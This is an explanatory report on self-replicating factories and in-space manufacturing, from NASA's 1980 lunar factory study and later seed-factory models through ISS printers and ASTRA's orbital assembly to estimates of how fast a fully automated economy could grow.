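In the first stage, Robot 1 would build Robot 2, copy its own software onto a diskette, put it into the new robot's computer and press the start button. Robot 2 would then build Robot 3. The team called this the "fertility test", because it would prove that the copy could reproduce too. The robots' computers would not be connected, so an audience could see that each robot was independent. Bolts would hold the parts together instead of glue or welds, so the robots could take one another apart and repeat the demonstration.

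The team expected the first stage to take about five years and cost $5 million to $50 million in 1980 dollars. The main difficulty was that robot arms were built by hand and hadn't been designed for robots to assemble. The arms were also weak for their weight and might not be able to lift each other's parts.

Closure would become a practical problem in the third stage, because each new machine would add new parts to make. The robots would still start with manufactured materials such as metal bars and sheets. Eventually, the factory would have to start with soil. The team wanted such a factory operating on the Moon early in the twenty-first century.

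NASA did not fund the programme. The team mentioned two difficulties that may help to explain why. The space shuttle still took up a large part of the agency's budget, and a report from the same year had found that NASA was 5 to 15 years behind the leading edge in computer science.

The Lego robots and the Cornell cubes have since achieved a simple form of the first stage, but they were far less capable than the industrial arms the NASA team had in mind. FANUC's factories cover much of the second stage but still rely on people and outside suppliers. Nobody has completed the third stage. Robots help make many kinds of industrial machinery, but no group of robots has built all the machines needed to make its own parts.

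## Later plans to grow industry from a small starter factory

NASA's lunar factory would have needed about 100 tons of machinery before it could begin to copy itself. Later designers have mostly looked for ways to start smaller. Their seed factory would begin with a few simple machines, import the parts that are hard to make, and produce a larger share of its own equipment in each generation.

### The starting kit

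Another team at the 1980 summer study had explored this idea for a factory in orbit. Freitas and Gilbreath describe the team's "starting kit", the smallest and simplest set of equipment that could turn raw material into a second generation of tools. The team listed about 220 manufacturing processes used on Earth and judged more than 40 suitable for early use in space. It ruled out most ordinary cutting methods because clean metal surfaces stick together in a vacuum, an effect called cold welding.

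One version of the kit would use cold welding. It would fire metal powder at the mouth of a die, where the grains would weld together while rollers slowly drew out the growing part. Another would mix the powder with a binder to make a metal clay, shape it like pottery and bake it until the grains fused.

The kit would then make tools it lacked at first. To make screws, for example, it would cast a base plate from basalt, cut grooves into steel dies with a laser, and roll aluminium rods between the dies.

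But the kit couldn't make another laser. A common type uses carbon dioxide, and the team estimated that it would take 10 to 100 tons of lunar soil to supply the carbon for one laser tube. Lubricants also need elements that are rare on the Moon. For electronics, the team suggested basalt circuit boards coated with aluminium, and chips made with ion beams instead of the usual light-sensitive chemicals. The team argued that this was feasible but did not design the plant.

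### From 12 tons to a lunar industry

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models the idea in a spreadsheet. The first set of equipment weighs 7.7 tons. It has eight 3D printers, five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, a power station and three humanoid robots.

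This set can't copy itself. It makes cruder machines from poor alloys, and these machines have to be 2.5 times as heavy to be strong enough. The machines then improve with each generation, roughly repeating in a few decades the industrial progress made from the 1700s to the present. The percentages below are the share of electronics that Metzger and colleagues want made on the Moon.

| Generation | Who controls it | Electronics |
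|---|---|---|
| 1 | People on Earth or at a lunar outpost | Complete machines come from Earth |
| 2 | People on Earth | Boxes of electronics come from Earth |
| 2.5 | People on Earth | The Moon makes a few crude components |
| 3 | People on Earth, with trials of autonomy | 90% local, but chips come from Earth |
| 4 | Robots under close supervision | 95% local; work starts on chip-making machines |
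| 5 | Robots under loose supervision | 99% local, including chips |
| 6 | Robots, almost entirely | 100% local |

A radio signal takes about 2.5 seconds to reach the Moon and return. To cope with the delay, an operator would work in a simulation of the site, and the robot would imitate the operator's movements as closely as it could. This method would need more operators as the industry grew, and it wouldn't work in the asteroid belt, where Metzger and colleagues want the industry to go next. They therefore expect robots to take over from the operators, and think that robots able to learn from simple rewards and penalties would be enough for the lunar stage.

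The model's best-known result is that 12 tons landed over about 20 years could start a self-sufficient industry with 156 tons of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. In a faster scenario, the industry reaches 40,000 tons and as many as 100,000 robots, but it needs 41 tons from Earth rather than 12.

### Which assumptions matter most

The two scenarios differ only in how fast the factory works. The 12-ton plan runs at half the maximum rate on average, yet it ends with about 1/250 as much equipment. Each generation builds the next, so halving the output at each of six steps would by itself cut the final total by a factor of 64. The rest of the difference probably comes from fixed jobs, such as making 80 tons of construction equipment, which take up a larger share of a small factory's output.

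In the fast scenario, each printer makes 0.5 kg of parts an hour. Commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At those speeds, Metzger and colleagues say, a generation could take as long as 10 years instead of two. Adding printers helps only up to a point, because the factory has to reproduce them too. A 300 kg printer that makes 0.1 kg an hour and runs 70% of the time needs nearly six months to print its own mass. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting most parts in them, which should be much faster.

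The result is also sensitive to sunlight and to the robots' speed. Cutting the share of time with solar power from 70% to 40% reduces growth more than tenfold. If assembly takes the robots three times as long, the landed mass rises to about 83 tons, or the plan takes another six to eight years.

The model accounts for wear more roughly. It scraps most equipment at the end of each generation, a cautious allowance for breakdowns, but keeps the robots. A robot that worked whenever there was power would run for about 12,000 hours in a two-year generation, nearly ten times the best endurance figure for a humanoid in a factory.

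These assumptions mostly affect the speed and cost of growth. Whether the industry can ever do without Earth depends on the electronics, and the table's percentages for electronics are targets that Metzger and colleagues chose, not results of their model. Electronics make up about 390 kg of the first 7.7 tons, or 5%. If that share held, the 40,000-ton industry would contain 2,000 tons of electronics, nearly 50 times the total mass the plan lands on the Moon.

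Metzger and colleagues recognise that importing so much would be unaffordable. They expect that after a couple of decades of progress, robots will build chip-making machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. Their model allows for dust-free buildings for the machines, but it doesn't trace the parts, chemicals and spare equipment a chip plant would need.

The costs are also incomplete because they leave out technology development and operators' pay. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) describes the model as idealized and recommends growing the industry beside a human outpost. It estimates that the outpost and the industrial hardware together would take less than 30% of the Space Station partners' civil space budgets.

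### Motors and vacuum tubes

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, would avoid the chip plant by designing a factory that doesn't use chips. He argues in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* that closure is achievable only with few materials, kinds of parts and manufacturing processes. The most important part is the electric motor, because a factory that can make motors and simple structures can also make lathes, drills, pumps, diggers and more 3D printers.

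Ellery's group has built several prototype motors:

- In the first, wires that shorten when heated turned a rotor. The printed plastic parts were too rough and caused too much friction.
- A version in aluminium and steel turned with good force, but only about once a second, because the wires had to cool between pulls.
- A conventional motor with a core of steel and plastic layers worked far better. The group then printed the steel layers, but joined them with small struts that would let unwanted currents flow through the core.

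The conventional motor design uses coils instead of permanent magnets, because strong magnets need rare-earth metals that are scarce in lunar soil. Someone still has to wind wire around each part of the core and assemble the motor. In *The Machine to End All Machines*, Ellery (2018) reports significant progress towards fully printed motors, but the group was still a long way from a machine that could make a motor from soil.

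For electronics, Ellery rules out chips because a modern chip plant costs about $10 billion and uses around 30 complex processes. Ellery instead proposes vacuum tubes, which control a current by steering electrons through a vacuum and need only a few materials, such as glass, nickel and tungsten.

Vacuum tubes also make very weak computers. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, used about 18,000 tubes and 150 kilowatts to do 5,000 additions a second. Ellery would get more from the tubes by wiring them directly into neural networks instead of a general-purpose computer. If each artificial neuron took three tubes, 18,000 tubes would make about 6,000 neurons. That might be enough to control an arm's joints or steer a rover around rocks, but it is tiny compared with the networks that let today's robots recognise objects and plan tasks.

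Ellery accepts that mining and manufacturing require flexible behaviour and is encouraged by recent progress in deep learning, but deep learning runs on chips that the factory can't make, which is a serious difficulty for the design. The machines could take instructions from computers on Earth, or the factory could import a few processors. Both options would be practical, but they would give up the full closure that justified using vacuum tubes.

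In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, a paper about traces that alien machines might have left on the Moon, Ellery (2025) keeps to the principle of simplicity. Each 20-ton factory module would need 2 megawatts of electricity, about six times as much per ton as NASA's design. Ellery proposes to supply it with nuclear reactors that would be made from lunar materials and could run through the two-week night. Metals from asteroids would supply what the Moon lacks.

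*Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) similarly proposes simple mechanical controls for its machines because such controls are easier to make than semiconductors.

### Machines that eat the desert

In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a self-copying industry on Earth. Small robots called auxons would run on ceramic tracks across a desert, dig up the topsoil, extract its metals in very hot ovens, and build solar panels, tracks and more auxons. Freitas and Merkle give the robots' size as 10 to 30 cm and the doubling time as three to six months.

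The chemistry is the most developed part. Heated silicon takes oxygen from iron, magnesium and some other metals in the soil, and becomes quartz. Carbon then turns the quartz back into silicon and helps to extract aluminium. The process recycles its chemicals and works with the ten most common elements in desert soil. However, some steps need temperatures of up to 2,300°C, and hydrogen could easily leak out of equipment that hot and explode.

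Lackner and Wendt wanted simple, cheap robots that respond only to what is nearby. Bass, in *Robot, Build Thyself*, quotes Lackner as saying that an auxon can "jump off a cliff and you won't miss it." Even simple robots need some electronics, though, and Freitas and Merkle point out that the proposal doesn't specify materials for the auxons, their sensors or the chip plant. The proposal shows that a colony could supply its own process chemicals, but not that it could supply its own parts.

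Growth forecasts are also very sensitive to the doubling time. Bass writes that a system the size of a football field that doubled every six months could cover North America in ten years. But ten years allows only 20 doublings, which would cover about 5,600 square kilometres, less than the area of Delaware. If the system doubled every three months, it would cover the continent in about eight years.

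### A probe that copies part of itself

In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) set a more modest goal. Their spacecraft would mine asteroids and print copies of its mechanical parts, but bring its chips, solar cells, lenses and wiring from Earth. They estimate that it could replicate about 70% of its mass, or 47 of 70 kg.

The true figure is probably lower, because the 47 kg seems to include the full mass of the mining and printing equipment, even though the design imports the wiring and other electrical parts inside it.

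Even at 70% closure, replication saves little launch mass. Each copy needs 23 kg of parts from Earth, while an ordinary probe without the mining and printing equipment would weigh about 25 kg. The first replicating probe is 45 kg heavier than an ordinary one, so by these figures it would have to make more than 20 copies before it saved any launch mass. Borgue and Hein are more optimistic and expect a benefit on missions with more than about a dozen probes. Most of what the probe makes is equipment for making more probes, so high closure is a poor guide to how much useful hardware it provides.

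### Why closure doesn't pay on Earth

RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, is the best-known attempt to raise closure on Earth. It prints its own plastic parts, but people supply the metal rods, motors, sensors and electronics, and assemble the new printer. Early RepRaps are often said to make about half their own parts. That figure is based on the number of parts, not their weight or price, and excludes nuts and bolts. It can be misleading, because a printer with 50 printed brackets and 50 bought parts makes 50% of itself by this measure, but splitting each bracket into three would raise the figure to 75% without making the printer more capable.

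Open Source Ecology, founded by Marcin Jakubowski, is developing designs for a set of 50 machines, including a tractor, a brick press and an induction furnace, that a community could build for itself. People would build and run the machines, so the project is more about local self-reliance than automation.

The engineer Carl Feynman makes a more ambitious proposal in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*. His "Autofac" is a machine shop in a one-metre box, weighing 50 kg and run by AI in a distant data centre. Feynman estimates that a machinist would need a year to build a full-sized machine shop. The Autofac's machines are a fifth of the size, which he expects to make the job five times faster. Working day and night would make it four times faster again, but clumsiness would double the time, so the Autofac would copy itself about every five weeks.

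Feynman expects the Autofac's inputs to be 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else by mass. These proportions come from materials used in the US economy as a whole, so they are only a rough guide to the machine's needs. Later Autofacs would build steel mills, leaving people to supply a "starter pack" of about 1 kg for each copy. The pack includes the electronics, the most difficult and valuable part. Feynman's plan calls for a billion Autofacs within about three years, which would take a million tons of starter packs. At $1,000 each, the packs would cost $1 trillion.

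Several commenters doubted that the proposal would pay. One thought that such a machine had been technically feasible for decades with a remote operator, but couldn't compete with ordinary industry. Another pointed out that manufacturers use plastic housings and carbide cutting tools because they work out cheaper than steel ones. A machine that uses steel instead to simplify its parts list gives up those savings.

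A company that can buy parts cheaply has little reason to make them. Suppose a robot maker spends $50 million a year on chips. If it built its own $10 billion chip plant, it would need 200 years to recover the cost, even if the plant cost nothing to run. A specialist can spread that cost over billions of chips for thousands of customers. The same is true of bearings, screws and most other standard parts.

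Freight costs make closure more valuable in space, especially for heavy parts. Metzger and colleagues use launch prices that imply a cost of at least $40,000 per kilogram landed on the Moon, while Ellery assumes $2 million. At either price, making steel beams there makes sense. But a one-gram chip would cost only $40 or $2,000 to send. Even if a chip plant cost no more on the Moon than on Earth, it would have to replace 5 million imported chips to pay for itself at Ellery's price, or 250 million at the lower one. Chips are therefore likely to be among the last things worth making locally, as long as deliveries continue.

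A company on Earth can automate its work without reducing the number of different parts it needs. Feynman accepts that humanoid robots might gradually replace the workers in existing factories, and that this approach may be the one that succeeds. It relies on the economy as a whole, rather than a single factory, for closure, and is closer to what UBTech and other robot makers are attempting.

### Crude machines or good ones

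Designers of seed factories have to choose between crude machines, which are easier to make from local materials, and better machines, which do more work but depend on a longer supply chain. Which to choose depends on how long imports will last.

A one-ton factory of good machines that doubled every year but imported 5% of its mass would grow to 1,024 tons in ten years. A cruder one-ton factory that made everything itself but took 2.5 years to double would reach 16 tons. But the good factory would need 51 tons of imports. With only 10 tons, it would stop growing at about 200 tons, after less than eight years. The crude factory would catch up 19 years after the start, or sooner if the good one began to break down for lack of spare parts.

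Feynman defends simplification by arguing that a machine can be less efficient than ordinary industry as long as it makes products worth more than its inputs and then copies itself as quickly as possible. This is reasonable if a simpler design shortens the copying time, but crude machines can also lengthen it, as the heavy second generation does in Metzger's model.

The most practical starting design looks like a mix of crude, locally made structures and motors with good imported chips to control them. This gets the most out of a small imported mass, but the system can't outlast its stock of chips. Metzger and colleagues hope to solve this by improving the machines until they can make chips, and Ellery also expects simple machines to build more complex ones. People already know how to make each kind of machine, but the starter factory's machines would still have to build every intermediate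 tool. None of these plans lists the tools needed to get from a crude workshop to a chip plant.

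## Making materials and parts in space

Seed factories are meant to make finished machines from soil. The equipment that has worked in space so far performs only single steps of that process, such as extracting oxygen, printing a bracket or joining ready-made tubes.

### Oxygen from Martian air

MOXIE, an instrument about the size of a microwave oven, made oxygen on Mars aboard NASA's Perseverance rover. It was the first demonstration on another planet of in-situ resource utilization, which means making useful materials from what is found at the site. Martian air is thin and mostly carbon dioxide. MOXIE compressed it, heated it and used electricity to split one oxygen atom from each carbon dioxide molecule, leaving carbon monoxide. The oxygen atoms paired up to form breathable oxygen.

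MOXIE reached its target of 6 grams of oxygen an hour on all seven of its 2021 runs, which took place by day and night and in different seasons, according to MIT, whose researchers led the project. JPL's *NASA's Oxygen-Generating Experiment MOXIE Completes Mars Mission* (2023) reports a later best rate of 12 grams an hour, at a purity of at least 98%, and a total of 122 grams from 16 runs.

MOXIE, which weighs about 17 kg on Earth, made 0.7% of its own mass in oxygen. Running without a break, it would have taken about 1,400 hours (59 days) to make its full mass at its best rate, or 119 days at the target rate.

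MOXIE made 122 grams of oxygen on Mars at 6 to 12 grams an hour, which takes only 10 to 20 hours. The runs were spread over more than two years because the rover couldn't spare the power to operate the instrument continuously. People on Earth planned each run, but MOXIE had to carry it out by itself because radio signals take minutes to reach Mars. The last run produced 9.8 grams, so even at 12 grams an hour it must have lasted at least 49 minutes. The runs are good evidence that the chemistry works on Mars, but they provide very little evidence about how soon the compressor or the hot cells would wear out.

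A crewed mission would need much more oxygen, mainly to burn the fuel for the trip home. NASA has estimated that launching four astronauts from Mars would take about 25 tons. To make that much in 14 months, a plant would have to produce about 2.5 kg an hour, 200 times MOXIE's best rate. It would also have to run for 10,000 hours, at least 500 times as long as MOXIE did, probably with nobody there to fix it. The full system would include equipment to liquefy and store the oxygen. Michael Hecht of MIT, who led the experiment, told JPL that building this system would be a more useful next step than building a second MOXIE.

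Making oxygen locally could save a great deal of launch mass, but the oxygen wouldn't help repair the plant that makes it. If the compressor failed, the plant would need metal parts, which it couldn't make from air.

### Digging and melting lunar soil

The hardware has had less success on the Moon. NASA's PRIME-1 experiment was meant to look for ice near the south pole with a drill, TRIDENT, and an instrument to identify gases released from the soil. The drill could reach about a metre down by rotating, hammering or doing both at once (Zacny, 2025, *TRIDENT Ice Mining Drill for Lunar Volatile Prospecting*).

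PRIME-1 landed on 6 March 2025 aboard Athena, a lander built by the American company Intuitive Machines. Athena came to rest on its side in a crater, and the mission ended 12 hours and 45 minutes after landing, according to *IM-2 Mission Ends Less Than A Day After Lunar Landing*. Spaceflight Now's *Intuitive Machines' IM-2 Moon mission ends with lander on its side* reports that the drill couldn't get into the ground or bring up samples.

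NASA's *PRIME-1 Science* says the instruments were unable to meet their goals. Janine Captain, one of the experiment's leaders, said in NASA's later account that it had proved the hardware works in the lunar environment. Both statements can be true because the drill did move through its full range of motion, but moving a drill is much easier than cutting frozen soil with it. Even if the experiment had fully succeeded, it would only have shown whether there was ice to mine.

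Researchers have got further with simulated lunar soil on Earth. Oxygen makes up more than 40% of lunar soil by mass, but it is tightly bound to silicon and metals. In 2019, researchers at the University of Glasgow reported extracting 96% of the oxygen from simulated soil by passing a current through it in molten salt, which left a mixture of metal alloys. Blue Origin, an American rocket company, announced in 2023 that it had made solar cells from simulated soil. Its process melts the soil and uses a current to separate iron, silicon and aluminium.

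The solar cells are especially relevant to seed factories, which would need huge numbers of them. But during the tests, people could prepare the soil, replace worn electrodes and clear blockages. A lunar plant would have to do all of this without people, and handle material hot enough to damage the containers holding it.

Using the soil as a filler is easier. *3D Printing and Solvent Dissolution Recycling of Polylactide–Lunar Regolith Composites* tested this in the laboratory by printing parts from plastic mixed with simulated lunar soil, then dissolving the plastic to recover both ingredients. This reduces the amount of plastic needed, but a lunar base would still have to import the plastic and the solvent.

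Bricks are simpler still because they need only heat and a mould. China plans to test brick-making from lunar soil with its Chang'e-8 lander, due late this decade. SpaceX described a far more ambitious possibility when it bought the AI company xAI in February 2026, saying that factories on the Moon could use lunar materials to make satellites. Satellites need motors, solar cells and chips, and nobody has yet made even a simple part, such as a bracket, on the Moon.

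### Printing plastic parts

Printers on the Space Station use material refined on Earth. The first one arrived in 2014 and melted plastic filament to build test pieces layer by layer. Later comparisons showed some differences from pieces made on the ground, but engineers thought these came from ordinary variation in the process rather than weightlessness.

A second printer, the Additive Manufacturing Facility, can use about 30 kinds of plastic and has made more than 200 parts and tools, according to *Composites Additive Manufacturing for Space Applications*. Some of its plastics are tough enough for use outside the station. Most of the parts are single pieces, such as wrenches.

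The 200 parts are a small share of what the station uses. *Modeling the thermal behavior of photopolymers for in-space fabrication* reports that the station holds 13 tons of spares and still needs more than 3 tons of resupply a year. If every part had been a solid block of the largest size the printer can make, 14 by 10 by 10 cm, all 200 would have weighed about 350 kg in total, less than 3% of the spares on board, and the real parts must have weighed far less.

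With a printer in orbit, a crew can make spare parts as needed instead of guessing before launch which ones will break. Suppose a crew might need any of 100 different brackets, each weighing 100 grams, but only five will fail. Carrying one of each takes 10 kg, while printing the five takes half a kilogram of filament. The filament also comes from Earth, so printing doesn't save the mass of the parts that are used. The printer has to be light enough, or useful enough for other jobs, to justify launching it.

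### A steel part, a few minutes at a time

In 2024 the International Space Station received its first metal 3D printer, which a group led by Airbus built for the European Space Agency (ESA). It weighs about 180 kg, according to ESA's *First metal 3D printing on Space Station* (2024). A laser melts the end of a stainless-steel wire, and the machine deposits the metal in layers on a moving plate.

People did a lot of the work of setting up and supervising the printer. An astronaut installed it, and the crew opened valves to replace the air inside with nitrogen, which kept the hot metal from oxidising and protected the station from fire. Two operators on the ground oversaw the printing. Airbus' *Behind the scenes of the first metal part to be 3D printed* (2024) explains that the machine ran for two or three minutes at a time, then waited for an operator to check the result. The first part had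 more than 200 layers, and the team scanned each one and adjusted the height of the next.

Noise limits held printing to 3.5 hours a day at first and 4.5 hours later. The printer finished the part in August, and two astronauts took it out. ESA's *Metal made in space lands on Earth* (2025) reports that the printer made a second part in December and that the first was back on Earth by February 2025 for comparison with samples printed in normal gravity.

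ESA had expected each part to weigh less than 250 grams and take two to four weeks. At that pace, the printer would need at least 28 to 55 years to print its own mass in steel. It would deposit at most about 4.5 grams per hour of printing, compared with 100 to 150 grams for the commercial printers that Metzger and colleagues used as a benchmark for their lunar industry. An operational printer should be much faster, since this one was built to collect data and its operators were learning as they went. But it would still have to run for days without someone checking every few minutes, and none of the parts it printed could replace its laser.

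NASA was developing a printer, the FabLab from the American company Techshot, that would have done more of the finishing itself. It was designed to print metal held together by a binder, bake it in a furnace and mill the surface smooth. It could also detect and correct some defects during printing. The bound metal is similar to the metal clay that the 1980 summer study suggested for its starting kit. NASA cancelled the project. The *NASA Technology Maturation Plan for In-space Manufacturing of Metals* identifies the furnace's high power use as the main difficulty with this kind of printing.

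### Recycling the plastic

If a printer could reuse broken parts, the crew would need less filament from Earth. The Refabricator, a combined recycler and printer the size of a small fridge, began operating on the station in February 2019. The American company Tethers Unlimited built it under a $2.5 million NASA contract. It was designed to melt down printed parts, draw the plastic into new filament and print with it again.

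The crew still had to load each block of plastic and remove each finished print while a team on the ground monitored the machine, according to Jones in *Tethers Unlimited Inc. delivers 3D printer, plastic recycler hybrid to NASA*. The goal was at least seven recycling cycles, according to *Tethers Unlimited Recycler and 3D Printer Refabricator Operational on Board the ISS*, but there is no good public evidence that the machine achieved this in orbit.

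With no losses, a kilogram of plastic recycled seven times would supply eight kilograms of parts in total, or 5.7 kg if each cycle lost 10%. However, no more than a kilogram of parts would be in use at once. Recycling can help a fixed set of machines last, but it can't supply the extra material that a growing factory needs.

### A robot that built part of an antenna

In 2026, ASTRA, a robot from the California Institute of Technology, joined ready-made parts into a structure in orbit. DARPA paid for it under its NOM4D programme, which aims to build structures too large to launch in one piece. NASA's cancelled OSAM-1 mission would also have tried assembly in orbit.

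ASTRA went up on 30 March in a box of about a cubic metre, attached to a spacecraft that supplied its power and communications. It was meant to build the frame of an antenna 1.4 metres across from 11 identical sections, or bays. Two were already assembled at launch, and the robot was supposed to make the other nine like this:

1. The robot, which slides along three straight axes, takes tubes and aluminium joints from motorised dispensers.
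2. It puts them on a plate that holds them in position, and connects them.
3. It attaches a thin reflective film.
4. It pushes the finished bay out of the box to make room for the next.

Andrew Detor, who manages the programme at DARPA, compared the design to a construction toy and said it needed no "advanced algorithms" (Gough, 2026, *Automated Assembly in Space is the Future*). The robot doesn't have to search for parts or decide where they go. As at FANUC, the parts and fixtures are designed around a fairly simple machine.

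By early November, ASTRA had built one bay. DARPA had said before launch that the experiment would need no human involvement once it was in orbit, but it needed a great deal. *DARPA demonstrates automated in-space assembly under its NOM4D programme* (Kolibowski, 2026) reports that unexpected problems forced the team to repeat many operations. Engineers sent the commands and checked photographs of the results. When something went wrong, they tested a fix on a duplicate robot at Caltech before sending new instructions.

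The team could contact ASTRA only seven or eight times a day, for about 15 minutes each time. If the contacts were evenly spaced, the robot was out of touch for about three hours between them, and during that time it couldn't get past a fault it couldn't diagnose. The mission was due to end in December, and the team thought the robot was unlikely to complete the other eight bays.

Caltech called this the first autonomous construction of a structure in space. Nexithon Technologies' *Caltech's Robot Built One Bay of a Space Antenna in Orbit* (2026) objects that people prepared the sequence the robot followed and directed the robot from the ground. "Automated" describes the physical assembly better, and people diagnosed and repaired the faults.

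The need for help becomes a bigger problem as the structure grows. DARPA would like antennas at least 100 metres across, and each would need nearly 800 bays if the bays stayed the same size. To have an even chance of finishing one without help, the robot would have to complete each bay unaided about 99.9% of the time. Larger bays would reduce the number needed, but would require a larger robot.

ASTRA's tubes, joints and film all came from Earth. NOM4D's first two phases also explored making materials from simulated lunar soil, but the last phase uses only materials from Earth. NOM4D's other space experiment, from the University of Illinois, was due to launch to the Space Station on 29 November 2026 with flat carbon-fibre sleeves soaked in resin. Once heat starts the resin hardening, the reaction spreads by itself, so making a stiff tube takes little energy. A future builder could carry a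 compact stack of sleeves and make tubes as needed, but it would still depend on Earth for fibre and resin.

To maintain a structure, a robot must also be able to take it apart. NASA has ground-tested small robots that climb through a framework of blocks and bolt new ones in place. They can also undo the bolts, so in principle they could replace a damaged block in the middle of a structure, which ASTRA was not designed to do.

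### Spacecraft made of tiles

Rendezvous Robotics, a company in Colorado, wants to make spacecraft from hexagonal tiles, about a metre across, that find each other and latch together without a robot to assemble them. Each tile has its own sensors, processor, magnets and connections for power and data. Small versions have flown since 2019, and some joined up inside the Space Station in 2022.

Nexithon Technologies' *Rendezvous Robotics raises $20M for self-assembly* (2026) describes two further tests. In December 2026, 32 small tiles, each with six cameras and 12 magnets, are due to form a three-dimensional structure inside the station. No earlier than April 2028, seven tiles are to assemble themselves in open space, then separate and rejoin in a different arrangement.

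The station test should show whether the software can manage many connections at once, but it can't show how vacuum and repeated heating and cooling affect the latches, or whether the tiles can find each other without walls to keep them nearby. Like the Truss Links, the tiles arrive complete, so the spacecraft does only the last step of its own manufacture.

The design may be more useful for repair. Joe Landon, the company's chief executive, suggests storing replacement tiles in an orbital depot. A spacecraft could then swap a failed tile without waiting for a launch, provided the failed tile could still detach from its neighbours and rockets kept the depot stocked.

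## How fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself

Every system described so far has needed parts from outside, but industry as a whole already makes all its own machines. Apart from raw materials, the main input it can't manufacture is human labour. If robots and AI could do all the work, the economy could grow as fast as its machines could make more machines.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this kind of growth an industrial explosion in their Forethought research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect many factories to grow as a group by making parts for each other's machines, without any single robot copying itself.

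### An economy with one good

Imagine an economy with a single good, a machine that makes more machines. Each $100 of machines makes $125 of new ones a year and loses $10 to wear. The growth rate is:

g = 1.25 − 0.10 = 1.15 a year

New machines start work at once, so growth compounds continuously. The stock doubles in ln 2 / g = 0.693 / 1.15 = 0.60 years, or about seven months.

Wear has a fairly small effect. If the machines lost 20% of their value a year instead of 10%, the doubling time would be 0.66 years. Downtime has a larger effect. If the machines were fit to work only 80% of the time, they would make $100 a year instead of $125, and the doubling time would be 0.77 years.

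Repair labour has little effect on growth until robots can't supply enough of it. Suppose $5 of every $100 of capital is robots, and the rest is equipment they operate. A maintenance ratio of 0.2 lowers the growth rate only from 1.15 to 1.13. At 0.9, the economy needs ten times as many robots but still doubles in 11 months, while at 1 it can't run at all. An economy can therefore grow fast even when its robots can barely maintain themselves.

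### Two industries that need each other

Real industries depend on one another, so they have to grow in the right proportions. Suppose one industry makes machines and another makes materials:

| To make $100 a year of | Materials used up | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | $40 | $50 |
| Materials | $20 | $100 |

Machines again lose 10% of their value a year. With $100 of machines split equally between the two industries, the economy makes $100 of machines and $50 of materials a year. Machine-making uses $40 of the materials and materials-making uses the other $10. After $10 of wear, the stock of machines grows by $90 a year for each $100, a rate of 0.9.

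No other split can sustain faster growth. If only $20 worth of the machines were making machines, they would produce $40 a year and leave materials unused. If $80 worth were making machines, a shortage of materials would also hold output to $40.

Von Neumann, who devised the self-copying machine, also worked out how to find the best rate for any number of industries. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. In matrix form, the condition is:

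x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry, A the goods each industry uses up, D the goods that replace worn-out equipment, and B the equipment each industry needs. The von Neumann rate is the g at which every industry can grow together with nothing left over. If the output of even one essential good couldn't grow, g would fall to zero, however productive the other industries were.

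Governments already collect most of the data for A in input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), his 1945 projection of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

### Binder's calculation

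In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculated the von Neumann rate for an economy that used American production methods but no human workers. Binder combined 2017 tables for 398 sectors with government data on equipment, buildings and wear, and assumed no new technology beyond the AI and robots needed to replace people.

Binder's central case uses a $30,000 humanoid robot body that does the work of about four full-time employees because it works day and night. The AI runs in data centres, where $425,000 of equipment and buildings replaces about 130 workers. The data-centre figure depends on a central estimate of how much computing matches a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

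The table shows growth rates per year, from Binder's revised figures of May 2026:

| How much existing plants run | Free labour | Central cost of robots and AI | Ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| At full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Around the clock, with normal downtime | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week, with no downtime | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

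The central result is a growth rate of 0.79 a year, which means the economy would double in about ten and a half months. Replacing workers would slow growth only slightly because robots and data centres would make up just 1.4% and 0.5% of output. Construction would rise from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%.

The result doesn't depend much on using American data. Using a coarser method and assuming free labour, Binder found an average of 0.54 a year for 16 rich countries, the same as for the United States. Germany was the slowest at 0.39.

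### Depletion, delay and consumption

Binder then adds three things that slow growth. The rates below are cumulative, so each row includes the costs in the rows above it:

| Cost added | Around the clock, with normal downtime | Every hour, with no downtime |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.85 (10 months to double) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Robots and AI | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
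| Delays | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Consumption | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

Metals would be only a minor constraint on growth. Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines might need two to three times as much equipment per ton as their ores got poorer, but the decline in all ores together would cut the growth rate by only about 0.02.

Oil is a bigger problem, because people have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and building enough capital for a fourfold larger economy would use up most of the rest. Burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. The rate before delays and consumption falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with electricity from nuclear plants, and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, which wouldn't last a night. Both rates are well below the 0.70 in the table, which is therefore too high for an economy that gives up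 fossil fuels.

Delay matters because a half-built factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy grows. If new machines in the one-good economy took L years to start work, the growth rate would satisfy:

g = 1.25 × e^(−gL) − 0.10

A six-month delay cuts the growth rate from 1.15 to 0.76, and a two-year delay cuts it to 0.43. Better machines also help much less when there is a delay. Doubling their output would more than double the growth rate without a delay, but with a two-year delay it would raise it only from 0.43 to 0.62.

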